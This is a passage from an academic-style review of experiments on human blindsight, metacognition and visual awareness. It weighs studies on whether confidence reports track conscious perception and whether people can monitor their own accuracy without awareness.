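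When people got the tilt right 75% of the time, they still bet on the real stripes only about 69% of the time. An ideal observer would show a similar gap, so it need not mean a partial loss of insight. Only noise in the part of the trial with the stripes affects the answer about their tilt, whereas noise in both parts affects the bet. Random activity during the blank occasionally resembles the response to clearly tilted stripes, and then even an ideal observer bets on the blank.

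Peters and Lau then made the ideal observer's bets worse by adding random noise, to see whether it would match people better, but it matched them slightly worse. The model accounted for 56.5% of the variation in people's behaviour on average without the added noise, and for 56.3%, 55.5% and 53.9% as the noise increased. This decline was statistically reliable but small, so the experiment is strong evidence against a large loss of insight but much weaker evidence against a slight one.

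People bet on right answers more often as the stripes became clearer, but they bet on wrong answers only about half the time, however clear the stripes were. If they had bet on whichever part seemed to contain something, without judging their answers, they would have bet on clear stripes even when they got the tilt wrong.

What this shows about awareness depends on the definition of awareness. Peters and Lau count people as aware of a target if their sense of being right can distinguish a trial with a target from one without. By this standard, a hunch with nothing visual about it counts as awareness, as long as it tracks the visual evidence. Block's imaginary super-blindsighter, who just knows that there is an X in his blind field, would be aware of the X. This definition assumes the measurement claim, so the experiment can't test the requirement claim.

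Peters and Lau partly dealt with this in a control study, where people chose the part of the trial in which the stripes looked more *visible*. People could also do this as soon as they could tell the tilt, so accuracy, confidence and visibility all rose from chance together. The task therefore showed no discrimination without insight, but it also had no condition that could test whether insight depends on visibility.

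### Noticing something without noticing which way it tilts

Comparing a stimulus with a blank also has a drawback: a person can notice that *something* flashed up without noticing its tilt, and this may be enough for her to prefer that part of the trial. Rajananda, Zhu and Peters therefore showed a face in both parts, gave only one of the faces an emotional expression, and still found no sign of blindsight (*Normal observers show no evidence for blindsight in facial emotion perception*, 2020).

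Amerio, Michel and colleagues (2024), in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, applied the same idea to a simpler stimulus. Each trial had two parts. Two short vertical lines, one above the other, were slightly out of line in one part and exactly aligned in the other. Twelve people said which way the lines were displaced in each part, and in which part the displacement was more visible. The researchers either masked the lines or showed them unmasked for only one to three milliseconds. The best of the several models they compared assumed an observer who uses slightly less than all the evidence when judging visibility. They describe this as a mild form of blindsight-like behaviour but don't consider it conclusive.

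They also mention a 2023 preprint by Elosegi and colleagues, who showed people a stream of images and asked whether most of them were of living or non-living things. Volunteers could do this without being aware of the answer, the first positive result with a method of this kind. It may be easier to lose awareness of the general character of many images than of the tilt of one pattern. But so far the evidence for any gap between discrimination and awareness in healthy people is weak, and the gap in the experiment with the lines was much smaller than GY's.

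### Equal accuracy, different reports

An experimenter can also look for reduced awareness rather than none. In *Relative blindsight in normal observers and the neural correlate of visual consciousness*, Lau and Passingham (2006) sought two conditions in which people did equally well but reported seeing the target more often in one. They called this relative blindsight.

In one experiment, a square or a diamond flashed on a screen, followed by a mask whose inner edge fitted closely around the shape without covering it. Masks like this interfere most at intermediate delays and little at very short or long ones, so accuracy can be the same at two different delays. People identified the shape about equally well when the mask came 33 or 100 milliseconds after it, but at the shorter delay they were significantly less likely to say that they had seen the shape and not just guessed. Brain scans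 showed greater activity in part of the prefrontal cortex at the longer delay, when people more often reported seeing the shape.

In *Relative blindsight arises from a criterion confound in metacontrast masking*, Jannati and Di Lollo (2012) argue that people used different clues at the two delays. At 33 milliseconds, the visual system merges the shape and the mask into a single image, with four small dark triangles where the two don't quite meet. People can work out from the triangles whether the shape was a square or a diamond. At 100 milliseconds, they see the shape itself. They may well be less willing to say they "saw" a shape when they had to infer it.

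To test this, Jannati and Di Lollo first repeated the experiment with 30 students and got the same result. They then replaced the shapes with two columns of dots and asked 22 other students which column had a dot missing. Merging this target with its mask provides no extra clue. Accuracy was equal at delays of 28 and 250 milliseconds, and also at 56 and 112 milliseconds, and within each pair people reported seeing the target about equally often. In a third experiment, the researchers told 11 new students to press "seen" if they "think that" they saw the target, instead of if they "actually saw" it. Reports of seeing went up a great deal, but accuracy didn't change.

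Balsdon and Azzopardi, in *Absolute and relative blindsight* (2015), attribute the effect to response bias. In their replication, it disappeared when they measured accuracy with a task in which bias has little influence. It also depended on which confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 4, they counted as "seen". The two conditions differed when only 3 and 4 counted, but not when 2 counted as well.

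Peters and colleagues don't think this second finding is a problem. They compare it to asking whether more people are overweight in the United States than in Hong Kong. A cutoff of 200 pounds would show an obvious difference, but a cutoff of 50 pounds would hide it, because nearly everyone in both places would count as overweight. They also point out that people have little reason to favour "square" over "diamond", and that later experiments found the effect using d′ and using stimuli whose clues are better matched. But they concede that the timing in the 2006 experiment wasn't carefully monitored and that the effect is small, though replicable. Lau's laboratory has since moved on to other methods.

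The comparison with body weight is fair, and relative blindsight may well be real. But it is less informative about self-monitoring than it seems, because it concerns how often people say "seen", which is closer to metacognitive bias than to metacognitive sensitivity.

Confidence can also differ when accuracy is equal because of how people compute it. Samaha and Denison (2022) describe a "positive evidence bias", in which people's confidence gives too much weight to evidence for their answer and too little to evidence against it. Suppose one picture provides 3 units of evidence for "left" and 1 for "right", and another provides 5 and 3. If both are equally noisy, people should choose "left" equally often, because the difference is 2 each time. But someone whose confidence mostly follows the evidence for her answer will be surer about the second. So even when accuracy is matched, a difference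 in confidence needn't reflect a difference in awareness.

### Using motion without feeling surer

*Study offers evidence of unconscious thinking impacting conscious decision making* (Medical Xpress, 2014) describes an experiment by Alexandra Vlassova, Chris Donkin and Joel Pearson that comes closer to testing insight. People judged which way a cloud of dots was moving. For part of the trial, the researchers kept the dots out of awareness by showing a different, suppressing image to the other eye. The suppressed motion still built up over time and combined with the motion people could see, which made their decisions more accurate. But their confidence didn't rise to match, and the researchers detected no gain in metacognitive sensitivity. They concluded that people have poor insight into evidence they aren't conscious of, as the requirement claim would predict.

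A modest gain in accuracy should produce a change in confidence that is easy to miss, even in someone with perfect insight. As an invented example, suppose the ideal self-monitor has a d′ of 1 and says "sure" whenever her evidence is more than 1 away from zero. If suppressed motion raises her d′ to 1.2, her accuracy rises from 69% to 73%, but the share of trials on which she says "sure" rises only from 38% to 40%. The gap between how often she is sure when right and how often she is sure when wrong grows from 23 percentage points to a little over 27.

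Another possible explanation is that people rely on some moments of a display more for their confidence than for their choice. Extra motion at the other moments would then raise accuracy more than confidence, even if people could see all of it.

Matsumiya and Arai (2024), in *Does Unconscious Information Improve Perceptual Decision-making?*, doubt that the motion was unconscious. They followed the same procedure but used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye hide what is shown to the other. This suppressed the dots strongly during the first few hundred milliseconds, and the hidden motion then improved neither accuracy nor confidence. So the participants in the earlier experiment may have been partly aware of the motion that helped them. If so, we can learn little about unconscious evidence from that result, whatever the reason their confidence lagged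 behind.

### Overlooking something and barely seeing it

People can miss a stimulus because the image is poor, as in fog, or because their attention is elsewhere. Kellij, Fahrenfort and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of how relative precision of target encoding influences metacognitive performance*, describe how Kanai, Walsh and Tseng compared the two in 2010 using six detection tasks. Three tasks weakened the stimulus by lowering its contrast, masking it or suppressing it with flashes. The other three made it hard to attend to by adding a second task, making its location uncertain, or using the attentional blink, in which people often miss a second target that comes about 180 to 450 milliseconds after a first.

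One study examined how confident people were when they said they had not seen a stimulus. When the stimulus was weak, they were about as confident when they had missed it as when there was nothing to see. When they missed it through inattention, their confidence differed between the two cases. This suggests that people who overlook a stimulus may have some sense that their answer is unreliable.

The six tasks differed in many ways, so Kellij and colleagues compared two conditions at matched accuracy. Thirty-five students watched a rapid stream of images and looked for animals in the two that were blue. In the attentional-blink condition, the second blue image was clear but came 250 milliseconds after the first. In the other condition, it came after 850 milliseconds, but the researchers had partly scrambled it, adjusting the scrambling to equalize accuracy. The students got 70.0% right with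 the clear images and 69.3% with the scrambled ones. When they said there was an animal, their confidence was about equally informative in both conditions about whether they were right. When they said there wasn't, it was more informative in the attentional blink, though the difference only just reached statistical significance.

Kellij and colleagues can explain this without assuming a special connection between attention and insight. In their model, the evidence from scrambled animals varies more from trial to trial than the evidence from unattended ones. When people miss an animal in the attentional blink, the evidence usually falls just short of the criterion, so they have doubts. With some scrambled animals it falls far short, and people are as certain about those as about images with no animal. Constantly adjusting the scrambling may have added to the variation.

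A more recent experiment, *Perceptual and attentional impairments of conscious access involve distinct neural mechanisms*, found no such difference in metacognition. Thirty people looked for an illusory triangle in the second of two targets. The researchers either masked that target or showed it during the attentional blink, and adjusted the mask's contrast to equalise accuracy. So people don't always have better insight into their accuracy when they miss something through inattention than when it is hard to see.

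### One signal, two channels or two stages

*High-level cognitive and neural contributions to conscious experience and metacognition* (Maniscalco, 2014) compares three types of model based on signal detection theory to investigate what mechanism could explain data in which people discriminated stimuli equally well but rated their clarity differently.

In a single-channel model, one signal determines both the answer and the clarity rating. People can report less clarity at the same accuracy only if they set a stricter standard or if the signal varies in a different way. In a dual-channel model, two parallel signals can contribute to the answer, but only one contributes to the rating, so a person can do well by using information that never affects the rating. In a hierarchical model, an early stage produces the answer and a later stage evaluates the early signal to produce the rating. The later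 stage can lose information or add noise, which changes the rating but not the answer.

The hierarchical models performed best. Maniscalco then tested a further prediction, that something could interfere with the later stage alone. He found the effect of working memory on confidence that Shea and Frith cite, and it remained after he controlled for performance on the visual task. Perceptual accuracy and metacognition also diverged during a long run of trials, which he attributes partly to the two competing for limited resources in the prefrontal cortex. A later evaluation could help explain why people often identify things before they are ready to say they saw them, though *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness* also raises the possibility that experience takes longer to build up.

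Of the four claims, the constitution claim fits the hierarchical model best, because a theorist like Lau can identify the later stage with awareness. But Maniscalco's data were ratings, and the later stage may do nothing except produce ratings. Someone who thinks the early signal is already conscious can accept the whole model and treat the later stage as a judgement about an experience the person would have had anyway.

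The model offers less support for the improvement claim. If the later stage produces both the sense of clarity and the sense of being right, the two will rise and fall together without either helping the other. A dual-channel model would support the claim better, because the conscious channel would supply information to people's ratings that the other channel couldn't. In a single-channel model, awareness and insight both depend on signal strength, and awareness adds nothing once researchers have matched that strength.

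The requirement claim and the measurement claim depend on whether clarity and confidence come from the same late process. If they do, a person couldn't judge her accuracy without the process that also gives her a sense of seeing, and her confidence would be a good guide to her awareness. If they come from two late processes, she could have a well-founded feeling of being right about something she had no sense of seeing. The hierarchical model allows for either possibility.

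## Can the mind track its own accuracy without awareness?

If one late process produces both the sense of seeing something and the sense of being right about it, people should have no insight into whether their answers about things they didn't see are correct. The requirement claim predicts the same. GY's bets about stimuli in his blind field suggested that he had some insight, and several research groups have looked for it in healthy volunteers.

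### Catching errors about unseen digits

Charles, Van Opstal and colleagues (2013), in *Distinct brain mechanisms for conscious versus subliminal error detection*, flashed a digit (1, 4, 6 or 9) for 16 milliseconds. Between 16 and 100 milliseconds after the digit appeared, they showed a mask of letters that fitted tightly around the same spot. A sixth of the trials had no digit. Participants pressed one key if the digit was smaller than 5 and another if it was larger. They then chose between "seen" and "unseen" for the digit, and between "correct" and "error" for their key press. In the first experiment, participants heard an unpleasant sound if they took longer than 550 milliseconds to press the key. The second experiment didn't use the sound. Each experiment had 13 participants after exclusions.

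Under time pressure, participants got half of the unseen digits right, which is chance level. Yet they judged whether their answers were correct or errors better than chance, with a meta-d′ above zero. Without time pressure, both the answers and the error judgements were better than chance when the mask came 33 or 50 milliseconds after the digit.

Charles and colleagues explain the seemingly impossible combination of a d′ of zero and a positive meta-d′ by evidence that kept arriving after the key press. Suppose a participant's hurried answers are right 50% of the time, but a second later she could guess the digit's size with 60% accuracy. If she says "error" whenever the later guess disagrees with the key she pressed, she will judge her own answers correctly 60% of the time. This is monitoring, since she has to keep track of which key she pressed, but it is closer to a second attempt at the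 digit task than to an estimate of how reliable her evidence is.

The researchers also recorded the early error signal that Shea and Frith cite, a scalp response to mistakes called the error-related negativity. It appeared when people had seen the digit and was undetectable when they hadn't, even when the mask always came after 50 milliseconds, so that the picture was the same and only people's reports of seeing the digit differed. Charles and colleagues conclude that there are two kinds of self-monitoring, one that needs conscious perception and can label a particular answer as wrong, and another that works without it but only estimates how likely an error is.

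Participants said "seen" on only 3% or 4% of the trials without a digit, so they had a strict standard. In signal detection terms, a 3% rate puts the criterion about 1.9 standard deviations above the average evidence from an empty screen. If a digit raises that average by 1.5 standard deviations, the person will say "seen" for about 35% of such digits. The other 65% count as unseen, although their evidence still averages about 0.9 standard deviations above that from an empty screen. *Human observers have optimal introspective access to perceptual processes* lists this experiment among those open to the criterion problem for this reason.

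The shortest delay is a stricter test because people couldn't tell a digit from an empty screen (d′ for detection was 0.15 in one experiment and 0.01 in the other). Meta-d′ was slightly above zero in the first experiment, and Charles and colleagues report no such result for the second. In their discussion, they describe these trials as showing no metacognitive ability. So the solid evidence for insight comes from delays at which people could often detect the digit.

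Participants also needed prompting to show this insight. In a pilot study, most of them pressed "error" after every unseen digit. The researchers then explained that a blind guess is right half the time and asked people to judge their accuracy anyway.

### Two routes to a key press

Charles, King and Dehaene (2014), in *Decoding the Dynamics of Action, Intention, and Error Detection*, reanalyzed the recordings from the experiment with time pressure to test a model of conscious error detection. In the model, two routes process the digit in parallel. The fast route turns it into a key press without awareness. The slow route uses the instructions to identify the correct key and produces a conscious intention to press it. Whichever route first gathers enough evidence triggers the response. If the fast route triggers it and the slow route then selects the other key, the person detects her mistake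 from the mismatch. When she doesn't see the digit, the slow route never selects a key, so there is no mismatch to detect.

Charles and colleagues trained software to read from the brain activity on single trials where the digit had appeared, which key the person pressed, which key she should have pressed, and whether she was right. Only six of the thirteen participants had made enough errors with each hand to be included. For seen digits, the software could read all four. For unseen digits, it could read the position and the actual key press about as well as for seen digits, but it was generally at chance on the required key and on accuracy. The pattern was the same in trials where the mask came 33 milliseconds after the digit, though only four people had enough seen and unseen trials for this comparison.

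This fits the model, but it is weak evidence that awareness makes the difference. In the 2013 analysis of this experiment, participants answered at chance when they hadn't seen the digit. If their brains held so little usable information about which key was right, the software could hardly have found it, whatever the role of awareness. Keeping the mask at 33 milliseconds holds the picture constant, but signal strength still varies from trial to trial.

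### The risk in sorting trials by awareness

Jachs, Blanco and colleagues (*On the independence of visual awareness and metacognition*, 2015) also compared trials according to what people said they had seen. Participants judged the tilt of striped patterns and rated both their awareness and their confidence. Across three experiments, d′ was far higher when people reported more awareness, but metacognitive sensitivity rose much less. Jachs and colleagues argue that this challenges models in which one signal determines both the answer and the confidence rating, as well as the common view that metacognition is closely tied to conscious states.

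Sorting trials by people's own ratings can produce this pattern by itself. Imagine a woman whose d′ is 1 throughout, and who has only one signal. The word "aware" is just her label for strong evidence: she says it when the evidence is more than 1 away from zero, and "unaware" otherwise. She also rates her confidence relative to other trials of the same kind. Among the aware trials she says "sure" when the evidence is more than 1.5 from zero, and among the unaware trials when it is more than 0.5. An experimenter who analyses the two sets of trials separately will get these results:

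| Her report | Correct | d′ | Sure when right | Sure when wrong | Meta-d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Aware" | 82% | 1.85 | 51% | 34% | 0.72 |
| "Unaware" | 61% | 0.57 | 50% | 38% | 0.50 |

Awareness seems to more than triple her d′ but raise her meta-d′ by less than half. She even seems to have better insight into her performance when unaware, with an efficiency of about 0.87 compared with 0.39 on the aware trials. These differences are artifacts of splitting the trials by her awareness rating. That rating already contains much of the information about which answers are likely to be right, so her confidence adds less within each set.

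The example shows that the result of Jachs and colleagues would count against single-signal models only if the difference were larger than sorting by awareness produces. It doesn't show that the result is an artefact. Sorting by awareness is also nearly the opposite of the matching that Fleming and Lau recommend. Ratings are noisy too. If a person sometimes presses "unaware" for stripes she saw quite well, those few trials can raise her insight on "unaware" trials above zero.

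A later experiment from the same laboratory shows how much depends on the instructions. In *Similar history biases for distinct prospective decisions of self-performance*, Mei, Rankine and colleagues (2020) adjusted the brightness of a striped patch until each person reported awareness about half the time. The first analysis used data from 15 people, with 600 trials each. The researchers told participants to press "unaware" if they had experienced nothing or had caught a glimpse without making out the tilt. They also asked people to use both confidence ratings whether or not they had been aware, so that nobody would choose "low" after every unaware trial.

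The correlation between awareness and confidence was only about .22, roughly the same as between awareness and accuracy (.23) and a little higher than between confidence and accuracy (.17). Because the instructions encouraged people to keep awareness and confidence apart, the .22 is weak evidence about whether the two normally go together. The instructions couldn't have created insight, though, because someone with no information about her accuracy would be no more confident when she was right, even if she spread her ratings evenly. Mei and colleagues note that people did show metacognitive sensitivity on unaware trials in earlier studies with similar procedures, but "unaware" in those studies could include seeing that something had flashed up.

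### Insight without accuracy

Scott, Dienes and colleagues (2014), in *Blind Insight*, looked for people who did no better than chance on a task but could still tell their right answers from their wrong ones. They pooled eight experiments in which 450 students learned an artificial grammar. Each student memorised 15 or 16 strings of letters in what they were told was a memory test. The researchers then revealed that complex rules had determined the order of the letters, and showed the students 60 or 64 new strings, half of which followed the rules. The students judged whether each string followed the rules and rated their confidence from 50 (a guess) to 100 (certain).

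It is hard to identify students who are truly at chance. A student who has learned a little may score at chance through bad luck, and her confidence might then track her accuracy simply because she knows something. She will probably score above chance on later questions, so Scott and colleagues selected students on some of their answers and tested them on the rest. When they selected on the first half, the chosen students still scored above chance on the second half, with a d′ of 0.20. When they selected on the first three quarters, d′ on the last quarter was −0.06, which is indistinguishable from zero. The method worked partly because students generally got worse during the test, perhaps because the ungrammatical strings interfered with what they had learned.

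This left 33 students who performed at chance and had given both right and wrong answers with and without confidence. Their confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones about as well as it did for the 165 students who had learned something. They were right 50% of the time when they expressed some confidence and 42% of the time when they said they were purely guessing. Their confident answers were therefore no better than chance, and the difference arose because their guesses were worse than chance.

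Pressing the wrong key could produce a similar result. A student who knows a little, presses the wrong key and notices might report no confidence, which would lower the accuracy of her "guesses" below 50%. But then her confident answers would have to be about as far above 50% as her guesses were below it, which means at least 58% correct, and they weren't. Scott and colleagues also simulated 1,000 experiments in which the evidence varied more for one kind of string, and 1,000 in which the students' criterion drifted from trial to trial. Neither set of simulations was likely to reproduce the result.

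They suggest that some implicit process may use information unavailable to the original judgement to register a wrong answer and lower confidence. Another possibility is that good and bad evidence cancel out. Suppose a student judges half of the strings by a misleading impression and gets 40% right, and judges the other half by a useful one and gets 60% right. She is at chance overall, but her confidence will track her accuracy if she trusts the useful impression more. This would explain how insight can exist when d′ is zero, but it also predicts that confident answers should beat chance, and in the real data they didn't.

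Each student contributed only 15 or 16 test answers to this analysis, and the main result just passed the usual threshold for significance (p = .028), which is modest evidence for something so surprising. The finding also bears less on awareness than the name "blind insight" suggests. The students could see the letters clearly and had no time limit, but they lacked usable knowledge of the rules. The finding is a problem for models in which the answer and the confidence depend on one signal, but it doesn't show that people can monitor judgements about something they can't see.

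### Correcting a mistake without noticing it

People can also fail to notice their own mistakes even when they see everything they need to. In one well-known task, people have to look away from a target that appears on a screen, but they sometimes glance briefly towards it without realising. Sander Nieuwenhuis and colleagues found in 2001 that the early error signal was just as large after these unnoticed glances as after noticed ones. Many researchers concluded that the brain registers errors even when the person doesn't notice them.

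Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, dispute this. They count eleven studies with the same result, but six others in which the signal was larger for noticed errors. They suspect that cautious participants often sense a mistake but don't report it unless they are sure, so the "unnoticed" errors include many that people half noticed. In their own experiment, participants judged after each answer whether it was right, then bet money on that judgement. When people made a mistake and bet heavily that they hadn't, the signal was no larger than after a correct answer. When they bet little, it was of intermediate size.

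This is a good reason to distrust simple "did you make an error?" reports, but it has the same weakness as sorting by awareness. When a person confidently takes an error for a correct answer, it is probably one of the errors her brain had the least information about, so we should expect a weak signal with or without awareness. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* makes a related objection. A signal that is smaller without awareness is still present, and a strong signal may be what makes people aware of their mistake. The literature remains divided, as *Neural and behavioral traces of error awareness* also reports.

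The behavioural evidence is clearer than the brain signal. In *Becoming aware of subliminal responses*, Ficarella, Rochet and Burle recorded activity in the muscles people used to respond. Sometimes the wrong muscle began to contract, but too weakly to produce a response, and the person then gave the right answer. People corrected all of these partial errors but were poor at noticing them. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* extends the idea from simple movements to typing, and argues that typists can correct errors without being conscious of doing so. Correction is a form of metacognitive control, but it depends on monitoring, because something must detect that the action is going wrong. Dehaene (2026) still lists error detection among the things the brain can do unconsciously.

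The opposite case also exists. In *Error Awareness Can Occur in the Absence of an Error‐Related Negativity*, Dumsky, Maier and colleagues (2025) showed people a row of letters and asked them to classify the middle one by pressing one of three keys. The surrounding letters always belonged to a different key, and the researchers told participants that pressing that key was always a mistake. On a third of the trials there was no middle letter, only a mask. On those trials, a participant who pressed the key for the surrounding letters could know that she was wrong without knowing the right answer.

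Of the 33 participants, 21 were good at this, and the researchers analysed only their data. These participants caught 81.6% of such errors, compared with 84.0% when the middle letter was visible. When they pressed either of the other two keys on a trial without a middle letter, they couldn't know whether they were right, and they said they were unsure 93% of the time. The early error signal was missing after the errors they caught without a middle letter, but a later brain response, which researchers associate with awareness of errors, was present. The evidence for a contrast between the two responses is weaker than this suggests, because the direct statistical comparison narrowly missed significance.

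Even so, the experiment changes how we should interpret the missing signal in the digit experiments. The signal seems to depend on knowing what one should have done, but people can know they made a mistake without knowing the correct response. The signal's absence after an unseen digit therefore doesn't show that a person is unaware of her error.

### Strategies and hidden brain states

Metacognition also guides how people approach a problem, and Lynne Reder and Christian Schunn argued in 1996 that it often does so without awareness. In arithmetic experiments by Reder's group, people saw a problem such as 23 × 37 and had less than a second to decide whether to recall the answer or work it out. They tended to choose recall when the numbers were familiar, even if they had seen them only in a different calculation. They were judging whether they knew the answer by how familiar the question looked,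 apparently without realizing it.

In 2020, Aurelio Cortese, Hakwan Lau and Mitsuo Kawato tested whether people could learn about something they couldn't perceive. Participants lay in a brain scanner and chose between two options. The better option depended on the pattern of activity in their own brains at that moment, which a computer read from the scan. They learned to choose better than chance within two hundred trials, and this learning was linked to how well their confidence matched their accuracy.

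Reder's participants could see the problem and knew which strategy they had picked, and Cortese's knew which option they had chosen and whether it was rewarded. But in both cases, they were not aware of the information that guided them. These results count against the view that metacognition can use only conscious information. They are compatible with the view that it requires a conscious *judgement*, such as the feeling that a choice was a good one.

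### Unaware of what?

A defender of the requirement claim can say that people had some awareness of the stimulus. This is quite likely for the digits, given the strict standard, and for the striped patches, given the instruction about glimpses. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* gives this view some independent support. People who said they had not noticed an unexpected object still did better than chance at answering questions about it, such as whether it had been on the left or the right. This was true even of those who were highly confident that they had noticed nothing. The researchers think such people may be partly aware of the object and reluctant to say so.

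But that conclusion doesn't follow from the numbers alone. Anyone who believes in unconscious perception would expect the same result and would take the confident denials of awareness at face value. Counting every trace of sensitivity as faint awareness would make the claim that awareness is required true by definition.

People might also track their accuracy without any access to the stimulus, by noticing how easily the answer came. Strong evidence tends to produce quick, effortless answers, so someone who says "error" whenever she hesitated could do better than chance. Speed can't have been the cue in the digit experiment, at least for the six people in the 2014 analysis. When they hadn't seen the digit, their errors and correct answers didn't differ in speed, though errors were faster when they had seen it. Ease might still provide a cue in other ways, such as a slight pull towards one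 hand. If so, it would explain how metacognition can work without awareness of the stimulus, much as GY may have learned to use his own eye movements. It would save the claim that metacognition requires awareness only if that claim demands just some conscious feeling, and only if the person felt the pull.

Being aware of a stimulus is different from being aware of how well one is doing, and people can have either without the other. People who glance the wrong way see the target but miss their own mistake, while participants in the letter task knew about their mistake when there was no middle letter to see. Rausch and Zehetleitner (2016) add in *Visibility Is Not Equivalent to Confidence* that people feel confident about answers at levels of stimulation where they would report seeing nothing. So the requirement claim is false if it means that people must be aware of a stimulus to be aware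 of their accuracy about it, but they may still need to be aware of something, such as doubt, ease or a remembered key press.

None of the experiments rules out unconscious tracking of accuracy, because people reported on their accuracy in all of them, and nobody established whether they consciously felt right or wrong when they did. The digit experiment comes closest to showing such tracking. Its participants had to be told to make a judgement, which suggests that many of their judgements felt like guesses. Shalgi and Deouell's method of having people bet on the judgement itself would help test this. If people bet no more on their correct error judgements than on their mistaken ones, but those judgements were still right more often than chance, they would have been monitoring their accuracy without awareness of either the digit or their own success.

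## Do confidence reports follow what people experience?

Many experiments on awareness and metacognition treat a person's confidence as a sign of what she consciously saw. The idea goes back to 1884, when the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce and his student Joseph Jastrow questioned a common assumption of the time, that people can't tell two sensations apart unless the difference between them exceeds a fixed ratio. In *On Small Differences in Sensation*, they compared nearly equal pressures on a fingertip and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 3. Even when they gave a 0, meaning they had no preference for either answer, they were right more often than chance, so they had picked up differences they seemed unaware of.

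Researchers still reason in much the same way. If someone identifies a stimulus better than chance but her confidence does not reflect her accuracy, they infer that she perceived the stimulus unconsciously.

### What the measure assumes

In *Confidence in consciousness research*, Michel defends this inference but rejects its simplest version, in which high confidence on a trial means that the person consciously saw the stimulus and low confidence means that she didn't. He says that if an experimenter paid him $100 for every "guess", he would answer "guess" every time, even though he saw the stimuli. He looks instead at metacognitive efficiency over many trials.

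He then describes an imaginary world in which efficiency would measure awareness perfectly. It has four features:

- Unconscious signals make people's confidence less efficient.
- People judge their accuracy perfectly whenever they rely on conscious signals.
- Everything they consciously experience is available to their confidence judgements.
- They never consciously see things that aren't there.

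In that world, an efficiency of 0.7 would mean that conscious perception accounted for 70% of the person's ability to do the task.

Michel accepts that the real world is nothing like this, but he thinks only the first feature is indispensable. Without it, confidence would not measure awareness at all. If the other three fail, the measure is merely inaccurate, like a thermometer that always reads 14 degrees too high, and it can still be good enough for some purposes.

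Michel's evidence for the first feature comes mainly from the experiment with hidden motion and from GY's bets. Neither is as strong as he needs, since people may have partly seen the motion, and GY's blind-field bets were about as good as the evidence available to GY allowed. Michel also points out that when people say nothing was there, they are poor at judging whether they are right. He would expect this if missing a faint stimulus feels the same as looking at a blank screen, but differences in how much the evidence varies could also produce it.

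His remaining argument is that visibility ratings ("how clearly did you see it?") plainly measure awareness, and that confidence ratings mostly agree with them. The two kinds of rating also seem to depend on overlapping systems in the prefrontal cortex.

### Why confidence might say little about experience

Abid (2019), in *Deflating inflation*, objects to the whole approach. The paper criticises a proposal by Lau and his colleagues, who suggest that vision seems so rich in detail because people overestimate what they see at the edge of their view, where they can make out rather little. They call this "inflation". Part of their evidence is that people judging the tilt of a pattern were more confident in their wrong answers when other patterns crowded it than when it stood alone.

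Abid questions whether this confidence tells us anything about how the patterns looked. A person can be confident about what is in front of her with her eyes shut, and a student who has been reading Descartes may lose confidence in all his perceptual judgements without seeing any worse. Abid grants that experience affects confidence, since seeing a scruffy dog usually makes people more confident that there is a dog. But confidence has many other sources, so we can't infer the experience from it. People may be overconfident about crowded patterns because, outside the laboratory, they can move their eyes and look straight at them.

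Abid argues that blindsight doesn't show that confidence reflects awareness. Ko and Lau's model of blindsight assumes from the start that reports and confidence ratings reflect disturbed awareness, so it can't be evidence for that link. The agreement between confidence and visibility ratings may not be evidence either, because people asked to rate one or the other from 1 to 4 may make the same judgement in both cases.

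The strongest reply relies on the difference between the level of confidence and its pattern. Suppose a woman with her eyes shut knows that 70% of the stimuli are As. She always answers "A" and always feels fairly sure. She is right 70% of the time, but she is no surer when she is right than when she is wrong, so her metacognitive sensitivity is zero. The student who doubts everything equally also has zero sensitivity. Michel adds that feelings of hot and cold can differ from the real temperature in both directions and are still a good guide to it. If the possibility of a mismatch were enough to disqualify a measure, it would rule out every measure of consciousness.

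This deals with both of Abid's examples, but the argument for inflation relies partly on how confident people are, which Michel tells researchers not to take at face value. Looking at the pattern of confidence doesn't always help either. If the woman with her eyes shut sometimes says "B" for variety, and feels less sure when she does, her "A" answers will be right 70% of the time and her "B" answers 30%. Her confidence will then tend to be higher when she is right, although she has seen nothing. Michel recognises the problem and recommends showing the stimuli equally often and avoiding feedback.

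So it matters how often confidence and experience come apart, and by how much.

### Feeling sure and seeing clearly

Rausch and Zehetleitner had twenty people judge whether the stripes on a small shape were horizontal or vertical. The shape appeared for a fifth of a second, and the stripes ranged from absent to fairly easy to see. After each answer, people used a joystick to rate how clearly they had seen the stripes and how confident they were in their answer. Half of the group rated clarity first.

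When people rated their confidence in the bottom quarter of the scale, they also rated clarity there on 96% of trials. But when they rated clarity in the bottom quarter, their confidence was that low on only 62% of trials. The researchers chose a quarter as the cutoff because most ratings fell below it when there were no stripes. So people were fairly often somewhat confident about stripes they rated as barely visible, but they rarely had very low confidence about stripes they rated as clearer.

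Confidence and clarity ratings also reflected different information. At one faint contrast, people's d′ for the direction of the stripes was 0.88. Meta-d′ was 0.68 based on confidence, but only 0.10 based on clarity. When people got the direction wrong, they still tended to give higher clarity ratings to stronger stripes, but their confidence hardly changed.

There are two reasons to be careful about the first result. A quarter of the way from "unclear" to "clear" may not mean the same as a quarter of the way from "unsure" to "sure". People also saw the word "error" after every wrong answer, so they could have learned that their vague impressions were usually right. That would raise their confidence without making the stripes look any clearer. But it would also mean that confidence depended on something besides clarity, which is the possibility in question.

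Michel uses the difference between clarity and confidence reports to argue for confidence reports. Suppose a person sees the colour of a patch but not its tilt. On a clarity scale she may report a glimpse, and an experimenter may wrongly conclude that she saw the tilt. On a confidence scale she will say that she guessed. This is a good argument when people see things that are irrelevant to the task. It doesn't cover people who feel sure of an answer without seeing anything clearly, because their confidence would lead an experimenter to conclude wrongly that they saw the tilt. Michel accepts that such gut feelings might lead researchers to underestimate unconscious perception. He expects the effect to be small, since people's confidence is rarely as informative as an ideal self-monitor's. In the experiment with the stripes, however, confidence was that informative, with an average meta-d′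 of 1.2 against a d′ of 1.1, though the feedback may have helped.

### Confidence that shifts when appearance doesn't

Comparing two ratings can't show which one follows experience. In *Confidence reports during perceptual decision making dissociate from changes in subjective experience*, Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2025) added a measure that involves no rating by having people reproduce what they had seen.

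Each person saw a reference line 400 pixels long, then a series of lines between 370 and 430 pixels, each for half a second. After some lines, people said whether the line was shorter or longer than the reference and whether their confidence was high or low. After others, they used a mouse to adjust a new line to match the length of the one they had just seen. They found out which task to do only after the line had disappeared, so they couldn't look at it differently for the two tasks.

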